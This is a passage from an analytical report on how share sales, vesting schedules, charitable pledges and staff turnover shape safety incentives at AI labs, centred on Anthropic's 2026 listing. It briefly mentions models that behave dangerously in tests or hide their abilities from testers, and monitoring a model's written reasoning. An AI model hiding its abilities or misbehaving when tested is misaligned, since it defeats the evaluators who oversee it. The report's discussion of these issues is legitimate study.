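The schedule depends only on dates and published results. It has no condition like SpaceX's, which would have released more shares if the price had risen by 30%, so staff cannot get their shares sooner by pushing up the price. They still gain if the price is high when their shares are released, and thousands of them share the release date that follows the annual results. The boards in the vesting studies seemed to avoid concentrating executives' incentives in this way.

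### Trading plans with a sixty-day wait

Most staff must use 10b5-1 plans for sales beyond the first 45%. Anthropic makes many of them wait 60 days between adopting a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum for ordinary employees, according to Mint. Other large technology companies usually require these plans only for senior staff and let ordinary employees trade outside blackout periods.

Anthropic had been considering the requirement to fix share sales two months ahead since at least August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Teresa Greenip, an Aspiriant adviser whose clients include Anthropic staff, said it could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information internally. At an AI lab, that information could include a test in which a model behaved dangerously. If staff can trade on short notice, a cautious legal department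 might share the result with only a few people to reduce the risk of insider trading. With sales fixed in advance, more staff can learn about the problem and object.

10b5-1 plans don't remove the financial incentive to rush a release. Suppose an employee adopts a plan on 1 March to sell 5,000 shares on 3 May. In April her team has to choose between releasing a model that month and testing it until June. She cannot bring her sale forward or add to it, but an April release could raise the price she gets on 3 May. In the terms of the break-even example, she has a planned sale between the decision and the possible harm.

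A minimum price in the plan may strengthen her interest in the share price. With a minimum of $90 and a share price of $88, she sells nothing. If a release then lifts the price by $3, her shares sell for $455,000 before tax.

From mid-2027, staff will probably sell on different dates, because each chooses their own. That should weaken any shared pressure to release a model before a particular day. The pressure should therefore be strongest before the annual results, when everyone is waiting for the same 35%.

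### The charitable match

Anthropic promised to match employees' donations of their shares to charity with shares of its own. It adds three shares for each one that early employees donate, on up to half of their vested shares, and one for each that later hires donate, on up to a quarter.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that the pledges were worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. On those estimates, the match would average 2.3 shares for each share pledged. If every pledge qualified for either the three-to-one or the one-to-one rate, about two thirds of the pledged shares would be matched at three to one.

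Staff have pledged about 240 million shares, or 8% of the 3.15 billion that they and others in their group seem to hold. That is far below the ceilings of a half and a quarter. Staff held back less than this gap suggests, because the ceilings apply only to vested shares and some former staff and consultants in the group may not qualify.

The match costs existing shareholders more than it costs the company in cash. The reserved shares are worth about $46 billion at $83 each, or about 3% of the company, so a shareholder with $10 million gives up roughly $300,000. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for these gifts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. According to Gulf News, it would have made an operating profit of $2.46 billion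 without stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, so the two items together cost about $3 billion.

Separately, Anthropic has given 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of all this giving rises and falls with the share price.

### How a gift changes the giver's stake

Employees who have pledged shares still own them until they give them away, so they would lose as much from an accident as before. UA.News notes that the final total depends on whether staff keep their promises. The founders have their own pledge, which is revocable, but a completed gift is irrevocable. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes the shares irrevocably and later makes grants on the donor's advice.

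If an early employee with $40 million in vested shares gives away half, her fund receives the $20 million of shares and another $60 million from the match. The table compares her position with that of colleagues who keep or sell the same number of shares, ignoring tax.

| What she does with half of her shares | Her own loss if the price later halves | Her fund's loss | Cash she has received |
|---|---|---|---|
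| Keeps them | $20 million | None | None |
| Sells them | $10 million | None | $20 million |
| Gives them to a fund that keeps the shares | $10 million | $40 million | None |
| Gives them to a fund that sells at once | $10 million | None | None |

An accident would cause her the same personal loss whether she sells shares or gives them away. If the fund keeps the shares and she values its grants as much as her own money, an accident would cost her $50 million, more than if she had given nothing. If the fund sells them, the gift halves her stake in Anthropic's future.

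Timing also matters. Suppose she has pledged the shares but not yet given them, and must decide whether to adopt the safety measure that lowers the price by 2% now and is worth 5% by year three. Her fund will sell its shares as soon as it gets them, and she will keep the other half. The measure brings her $600,000 on her own shares but costs the fund $1.6 million. If she values a dollar in the fund at more than about 38 cents of her own money, the measure leaves her worse off. The company's match makes the fund's loss four times as large as it would otherwise be. This calculation leaves out the concern she presumably has, as a generous person, for the people an accident might hurt.

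Giving shares away also affects the extinction calculation differently from selling them. With the logarithmic function, an employee with $40 million in shares would accept an added risk of death of up to 0.53% for a 5% rise in the share price. If she first sold half her shares for cash, she would accept up to 0.27%. If she gave half away instead, she would accept up to 0.57%, slightly more than if she kept them all, because she would be poorer and the remaining gain would matter more to her. With the bounded function, her limit would be 0.027% if she kept all her shares, 0.014% if she sold half and 0.055% if she gave half away.

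Where the money goes could also affect outside scrutiny. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Such groups could pay for safety work that no lab has a financial reason to fund. But a group that relies on a fund that still holds mostly Anthropic shares would lose income if it published something that lowered their price.

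### What staff holdings are worth on paper

The 3.15 billion shares implied by the first-day release would be worth about $261 billion at the listing price. That is an upper-end estimate of Anthropic staff's paper wealth, since the holders also include former staff, consultants and directors. Some of the equity may be options, whose holders must pay an exercise price, and some may not have vested. Tax would take a large part of the rest.

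The estimate also changes quickly. The same shares were worth about $351 billion at the opening price of $111.50 and $278 billion at the 20 November close of $88.30 reported by MarketWatch, a fall of $73 billion in two days of trading. An employee with $10 million of shares at the opening price would have had about $7.9 million by then.

Estimating a typical payout from such a total requires knowing how the shares are spread among staff. Early employees received options and grants when shares were worth very little, and many recent hires have yet to vest most of their equity. An average would hide the incentives that matter most here, those of people with both a large holding and a say over releases.

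### The first days of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the listing price, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion.

Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day. Staff and directors could sell up to 315 million shares, only 37% of that volume, and outsiders cannot yet tell how many they sold, according to MarketWatch. An employee who sold her first 10% at the closing price received $97.17 for every ten shares she owned.

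The price fell again on 20 November, when shares were falling widely. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had just fallen for a sixth day in a row, South Korea's main index lost 4.7% that morning, and SpaceX was down more than 5% before US trading opened. Some analysts blamed the fall in Anthropic's price on the prospect of insider sales. Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG warned of "a major wave of shares hitting the market", according to Gulf News. Given the wider decline, the fall is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff were selling heavily.

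Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote MarketWatch's article, expects the later share releases to weigh on the price for a year. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November listed the release dates, so buyers could already allow for them, though they cannot know how many of the released shares holders will sell. The first large test for staff comes after the annual results, which Kramer expects in January.

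## What the leaders own, have sold and have promised to give away

Sam Altman runs OpenAI but owns none of its shares directly. Greg Brockman, its president, has a stake worth nearly $30 billion. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about $20 billion of Anthropic shares and has promised to give most of them away. These differences help test the common claims that a leader with no shares has no financial reason to rush and that a leader with a large stake takes a long view.

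### Holdings and sales

In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman confirmed that he had no direct equity in OpenAI. He had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, where he appeared with Brockman (Constantin, 2026, *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’*), Altman said he "should have listened to Greg", who had urged him to take equity when OpenAI set up its ownership structure (NDTV Profit, *$30 Billion Mistake?*). He therefore appears to have received no grant when OpenAI switched to ordinary shares in 2025, or since.

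Brockman told a court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it. Four months later, Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026) estimated his whole fortune at $25.5 billion. Estimates of the value of private shareholdings can easily differ by that much.

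Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. US rules require listed companies to disclose the shares held by their directors and most senior officers, but those officers need not include the head of a subsidiary.

| Leader | Stake in their own company | Date | Known sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct equity, tiny indirect interest | October 2026 | None | Dina |
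| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion | May 2026 | Unknown | Associated Press |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, each | 237 to 241 million shares, worth $19.7 billion to $20 billion at the listing price | November 2026 | 3,378,378 shares, for $280 million before tax | Financial Express |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Unknown, but Alphabet's shares trade daily | – | Unknown | – |

If Brockman had sold the most OpenAI allowed each person in its staff share sales of late 2024 and October 2025, he would have received $40 million in total, about 0.1% of his stake. He would probably need OpenAI to go public to sell much more.

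Before Anthropic's listing, each founder held between 240.6 million and 244.2 million shares, including a few million options and RSUs. Each sold 1.4% of their holding. At $74 a share, each sale would have raised $250 million, so the founders probably planned to raise that amount before Anthropic settled on a price of $83. Together they sold 23.6 million shares, and no other existing holder sold any in the offering. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, kept all of his 9.5 million shares, nearly all of which are options.

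If cash from early share sales weakens safety incentives, the percentage sold matters more, and 1.4% is tiny. Each founder would still lose about $10 billion if the share price halved. If the cash instead makes people freer to be careful, the dollar amount matters more. A founder with $280 million has enough money to quarrel with investors or resign, and selling ten times as many shares would add little to that freedom.

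### The promise to give away 80%

Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price, the seven pledges total $112 billion, KSL reports. The pledge is narrower than one covering all their wealth. If it applies only to the shares a founder still holds when she gives, she could sell some first and keep the cash.

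The founders' promise is not legally binding. The Turkish newspaper article *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (Takvim, 2026), citing the listing documents, reports that the founders can withdraw it and had not yet distributed any money under it.

Some Anthropic shares are already in charitable accounts. According to Financial Express, the prospectus shows that Dario Amodei has irrevocable rights to vote 4,621,120 shares owned by donor-advised funds. Those shares were worth $384 million at the listing price. If he donated all of them himself, he has completed about 2.4% of his pledge, but the voting rights don't prove that he did. Other founders may have donated shares without keeping the votes.

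Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over Anthropic's controlling vote, because each has one vote in the company that holds the controlling share. If most of them can't agree, the controlling share's votes are cast in proportion to the public's. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

A founder who keeps the promise will give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left in Anthropic. The early employee in the matching example ended with the same split, so the result also holds for a founder who is about to give her shares to charities that will sell them at once. Her planned gift can be a reason to oppose a safety measure that lowers the share price before its benefits arrive.

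### How donors keep such promises

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates joined at its start in 2010. Its members promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lifetimes, but the promise is not legally binding. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found that the original US members' combined wealth had grown by 283% in 15 years, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of what they gave went to private foundations instead of directly to charities.

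That growth is about 9.4% a year, after whatever the members gave away. Most of the money is therefore still in their hands, but they have not necessarily broken the promise, because most of them have years left to keep it. Wealth is also a poor measure of progress on a promise counted in shares. Suppose an Anthropic founder with $20 billion gives away 5% of her remaining shares each year while the price rises by 9.4% a year. After 15 years she has given away 54% of her shares, but the rest are worth about $35 billion. At that pace she would reach 80% after about 31 years.

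Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". In earlier generations, Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his fortune, about $350 million, while Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from $1 million to found a university, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

Some of Anthropic's founders promised to give away money long before they were rich. Amodei joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, as a student in 2010, and Tom Brown and Jack Clark are also members, according to Takvim. This suggests that the idea of giving did not begin with the listing, though it is much easier to give away a tenth of a student's income than $16 billion.

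Even a completed gift may take a long time to reach a working charity. Private foundations have to spend at least a set fraction of their assets every year, and anyone can read their tax returns. Neither rule applies to an individual donor-advised fund account. A founder could move 80% of her shares into such an account in 2027 and fulfil the pledge before any working charity had received anything.

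Directors and senior officers of US listed companies must report sales and gifts of their shares within two business days, so the Amodeis' gifts will become public even if any grants later made from them do not. If the founders give as slowly as most Giving Pledge members seem to, they will still own most of their shares for the next few years, so the pledge will change their financial incentives very little in that period.

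### Does a leader without shares have a reason to rush?

Altman gains nothing directly when OpenAI's share price rises, so he seems to have no financial reason to hurry a release. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning in part of its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that elects a majority of its board as a body of "financially disinterested trustees".

Altman has no equity in OpenAI, but he still has a financial interest in it. Forbes estimated his wealth at $4 billion. It comes from other investments, some of which depend on OpenAI. A document shown in court in May 2026 listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth over $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest were $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion,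 $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

Helion has no revenue, and in 2024 it signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy in future. Altman testified that he had stayed out of the decision at both companies. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the previous one, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). At that valuation his stake would have been worth roughly $11 billion. He took no part in the formal decision, but the proposal made some employees uneasy.

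Helion raised money in June at a $15.5 billion valuation, and *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) does not list OpenAI among the investors. If Altman kept all his shares, they were then worth about $4.7 billion.

Altman's side investments give him much less financial incentive to move quickly than a large OpenAI stake would. If a six-month delay to OpenAI's models lowered the company's value by 5%, Brockman would lose about $1.5 billion on paper. If the same delay lowered Helion's value by 1%, Altman would lose about $47 million. Helion could also sell its power to another lab if OpenAI slowed down. An industry-wide pause would hurt him more, because every lab would need less energy. His side investments are therefore a better reason to distrust his views on regulation than his views on a particular release.

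Altman has also borrowed from JPMorgan against his start-up shares to invest in other companies, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*. Lenders on such loans can usually demand more collateral when share prices fall, so even an investor who never sells may have reason to worry about this year's prices.

Brockman also testified that he owned shares in Helion and in the chip company Cerebras, including at times when OpenAI planned to spend heavily on Cerebras chips, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. In 2017, Altman gave him a stake worth $10 million in Altman's family office. The head of Elon Musk's family office claimed in an email that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam", a description Brockman did not accept. These details came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the jury rejected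 later in the month Brockman testified, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Altman has no shares in OpenAI, but investors who want faster growth can still put pressure on him because he could lose his job. Mint reports that some shareholders have privately questioned whether he should lead the company through a listing, and have suggested the board's chair, Bret Taylor, as a successor.

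Altman's statements about a listing are at least consistent with the argument from small stakes. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he ruled out a 2026 listing and gave AI safety as the reason. He told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow more slowly than it could, and that if the share price fell as a result, "then it falls". Such a fall would cost him almost nothing, whereas Brockman would lose $300 million for every 1%. However, OpenAI could raise billions privately, so it had less need to list. Altman also reportedly held out for a $1 trillion valuation. If so, he must have wanted it for some reason other than money, because it would not have made him noticeably richer.

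### Power, rivalry and a place in history

Dina reports that when Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He also said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. People sometimes misjudge their own motives, and a chief executive has reasons to choose flattering ones, though Altman could have given a more flattering answer than power.

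Rivalry existed before anyone at OpenAI had equity. Brockman testified that, at the 2015 dinner that led to the company's founding, Musk asked the others whether they thought Hassabis was evil.

An example with invented scores shows how rivalry can make a leader rush even if she owns no shares. She scores being first to build a very powerful system as 100, being second as 20 and causing a disaster as −200. A careful schedule gives her a 40% chance of being first, so it scores 52 on average. A rushed schedule gives her a 60% chance, and scores 68 on average if nothing goes wrong. By her scores, she is better off rushing unless it adds more than about a 6% chance of disaster. If she minded losing less and scored being second as 60, her limit would be under 3%. She might accept more risk if she thought her rival would cause the disaster anyway.

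Wanting a place in history can also make a leader more careful, since her reputation can outlast her shares and her career. But leaders are also remembered for being first, and a leader may be more confident of avoiding a disaster than of beating a competitor.

### Does a large stake secure a long view?

Brockman has had little chance to sell, and the lock-up still covers most of the Anthropic founders' shares, so their current holdings are weak evidence that they are patient. Their sales and gifts after the lock-up ends in November 2027 will be better evidence.

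A large stake increases the financial reward for moving quickly. If a faster schedule raised the share price by 5%, each Anthropic founder would gain about $1 billion and Brockman about $1.5 billion. Under the pledge, about $800 million of each Anthropic founder's gain would go to charity, where an extra billion still matters after the first $20 billion, more than it would to the founder personally. A generous founder may therefore have a stronger reason than a selfish one to care about the share price, though her concern for other people may outweigh that reason.

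Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to KSL. The nonprofit can still profit from the stake.

Brockman testified that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" and that OpenAI granted his equity in 2018, when its commercial success was uncertain, according to the Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). Musk's lawyer pointed to a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The same person could hold both attitudes, and neither shows whether he would delay a model.

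Sam Bankman-Fried's case is a reason not to rely on a founder's stake or promises. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and owned a large stake in it, joined Giving What We Can, and argued for earning a great deal in order to give it away. He still took risks with other people's money. FTX went bankrupt, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

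## How long leaders and safety researchers stay

A founder's shares can influence a release decision only while she still has a say in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have kept very different proportions of their founders.

### Founders

Anthropic has kept all seven of its founders, who left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists all seven as members of the body that holds the founders' controlling share. If five of them left that body, founder control would end only after the 90 days mentioned earlier and a 450-day transition.

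Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 others, and all 11 had left by the end of March 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026). Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* counts eight departures since January, most of them after SpaceX merged with xAI in February. The prospect of a payout from SpaceX's listing, only a few months away, did not keep these eight at the company. But any whose shares had vested could leave and wait for the listing, and some may not have chosen to leave, since Musk was rebuilding xAI at the time.

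OpenAI named 11 founders in December 2015. Five were still there at the start of 2024, and three were left by that autumn: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. In August 2026 Altman was still chief executive and Brockman ran daily operations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Andrej Karpathy, another of the 11, joined Anthropic in May 2026, and Ross Nordeen of xAI joined the same year, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

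OpenAI is five years older than Anthropic, but age explains only part of the difference. When OpenAI was about as old as Anthropic is now, it had lost six of its 11 founders. Anthropic's record will face a harder test after November 2027, when its founders can sell the rest of their shares.

Leaders can also lose influence without leaving. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would hand daily control of Google DeepMind to its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

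### The people in charge of safety

The table lists people who have led safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates come from the companies' announcements, the leaders' own posts and press reports.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI, preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months |
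| OpenAI, Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | 2023 | November 2024 | Under 2 years |
| OpenAI, Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | By June 2025 | July 2026 | At least 13 months |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 months |
| Anthropic, responsible scaling officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 months |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Jan Leike | May 2024 | Still in post in November 2025 | At least 17 months |
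| Anthropic, safeguards research | Mrinank Sharma | Not public | February 2026 | Not public |

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could help cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees its rules on which safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI appointed at least its third head of preparedness in February 2026, 28 months after it created the job. No holder whose start and end dates are both known stayed for two years. In the earlier $10 million example, the accident happened three years after the decision, so none of them would still have been in the post to deal with it.

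People often stay at a company much longer than in any one post. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). Madry and McCandlish moved to other jobs inside their companies. Someone who moves internally can keep earning equity but may lose their say over releases, so a lab can have long-serving staff without anyone having been responsible for its safety decisions for long.

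The list is short and probably exaggerates turnover, because departures get more news coverage than people staying in their jobs. The 2026 departures at OpenAI also went well beyond safety staff. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 senior people who left between April and mid-July, including the heads of video generation and AI for science.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. It aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on the problem with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over the four years.

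That December the team published a study in which a weak model trained a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The strong model did better than its teacher, but usually not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had supported removing Altman the previous November, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. OpenAI dissolved their team ten months into its four-year plan and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it the promised share.

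That summer Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told US senators that the promise had always covered more than one team. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year, the team would get 20 units a year under the 2023 wording, which would be 2.5% of the 800 units available in the plan's fourth year. Under the 2024 wording, safety efforts would get at least 160 units that year, but routine product testing could count towards the total. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI met either version, because it does not publish how it divides its computing power.

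John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later. He then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In September 2024 OpenAI set up a mission alignment team under Achiam. The team was only loosely a successor, since it worked mostly on explaining and promoting the company's mission. OpenAI closed it in February 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist.

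PYMNTS reported on 12 July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving (*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*). According to Expansión, OpenAI then merged its safety teams with research under Mia Glaese and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems. Neither of the people who had launched the original plan still worked at OpenAI, with a year of the plan left.

Some of the work continued. At least two people who worked on the December 2023 study, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, stayed and in 2025 helped write a study of how to catch misbehaving models by reading their written reasoning. The idea of an automated researcher also survived, but the aim is now to make AI more capable, whereas Superalignment had wanted to automate research to make AI safe. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in July that Weng, who led Safety Systems until 2024, was rejoining OpenAI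 to work on systems that help build their successors.

### What the retention figures measure

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated how many people hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year. The middle column of the table shows SignalFire's figures converted to a yearly rate. Nolan reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that compares how many researchers and engineers each company hires with how many it loses.

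| Company | Still there after two years | Share leaving each year | Hires per leaver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page, and SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to matter. If SignalFire had followed 150 people at Anthropic, chance could have moved the result by about six points in either direction.

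The figures are also weak evidence of how early share sales affect retention. Anthropic's 80% covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Their second year ended by early 2025, before Anthropic's first reported share buyback that May. SignalFire (2026) gives no newer retention figure for the labs, but puts yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the labs' figures because it includes long-serving staff, who probably leave less often than recent hires. Still, the labs with the highest retention do not seem to lose people unusually fast.

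Zeki's ratio of hires to leavers depends heavily on how fast a lab grows. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 100 in a year and grows by 10%, it hires 200 people, or two for every leaver. If it loses 100 and doubles in size, it hires 1,100, or 11 for every leaver. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. At those growth rates, the 2025 ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. Growth explains much of the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and OpenAI's 5.7, but OpenAI still seems to lose people faster.

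Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies using public information, which may miss some people. It excluded managers and executives, so it would not count the departure of a head of safety. No lab seems to publish retention figures for its safety staff.

Paul Kedrosky, the investor quoted earlier, estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. A company whose staff grew by 152% a year would have the same median even if nobody left, so the estimate is not by itself evidence of heavy turnover. It also fits Andrew Benson's claim to CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* relays his remarks and gives the number of staff as 5,300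 in September.

Retention can also be measured by project. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and by 2025 only three still worked at Meta, TechRepublic reports. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 had left the company by August 2026. Llama's authors therefore left several times as fast. But Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other work in a single year, so a project can lose its team even when the company's retention rate is high.

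### What is lost when people leave

According to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), research programmes depend on trust, institutional memory and teams that work together for years. This is a journalist's judgement, but it is easy to see how it would apply to safety testing.

Suppose Hanna tests in March whether a model hides dangerous abilities and reports that it passed. The model failed two earlier versions of the test before she reworded the questions, but she never wrote that down because the change seemed trivial. She leaves in June. In September her successor runs the recorded version on a new model, which also passes, and nobody thinks of trying the old wording.

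Studies of other safety-critical work support the general point. A 2014 study by Ann Bartel and three co-authors examined nursing units in a large US hospital system. Patients' stays were about 1.3% shorter when a unit's nurses had worked there a year longer on average. Outcomes also worsened when experienced nurses left and when new staff joined, by more than the change in skills alone would explain. The effect is small, but it matters for fast-growing labs because arrivals as well as departures caused disruption.

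In a more extreme case, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for nuclear warheads had lost the knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. Scientists at Los Alamos later found that the material needed an impurity that the old process had accidentally left in and the modern process removed. The original workers had not known this, so even good notes might not have helped.

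Unlike warheads, a lab's AI models change within months, which makes turnover less harmful. Some of what a tester knew about a 2024 model would be useless by 2026 anyway, though knowledge of how tests go wrong probably lasts longer.

When leaders and researchers leave, a company also loses people who felt responsible for keeping its promises. Superalignment's share of computing power had two prominent advocates at OpenAI, and both left in the same week. Their successors could also ask for computing power, but they would have to argue about what colleagues had meant in a meeting they may not have attended.

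Newcomers are also in a weaker position to object. If the median tenure at Anthropic is nine months, half its staff joined too recently to have met the two-year service requirement for its 2025 buyback. Most of their equity is unvested and they have received little cash from it, so they are the least able to risk losing their jobs.

Benson told CNN that someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 could end up with much more money than a senior colleague hired in 2026. A new head of safety may therefore have less financial freedom to resign than researchers on her team who joined earlier.

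### What leavers take with them

Departures can also spread good practice. Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads similar research at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which made him head of preparedness in February 2026. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the world's safety depends on the least careful lab, moving an experienced tester to a weaker safety team could reduce total risk.

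The movement favors Anthropic, however. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If safety researchers move the same way, Anthropic gains methods from its rivals and gives them little in return.

Others have moved to organisations that test the labs' models. Beth Barnes, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. When Achiam left, he said that people could pursue the mission of AI safety from outside a frontier lab, according to Expansión. People in these jobs can often speak more freely and examine several companies' models, but they have only the access each lab grants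 them.

New companies are a less reliable place for safety work, because a team that leaves a lab together may not stay together for long. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which says it puts safety first, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 without having released a product. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that June, according to Verdict. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

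A researcher can take a testing method to her next employer, but she usually can't take confidential results about her old lab's unreleased models. Published papers used to spread some of those lessons. According to Financial Times reporting relayed by Nolan, DeepMind has since introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and has made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. As labs publish less, departing researchers become a more important way for such knowledge to spread.

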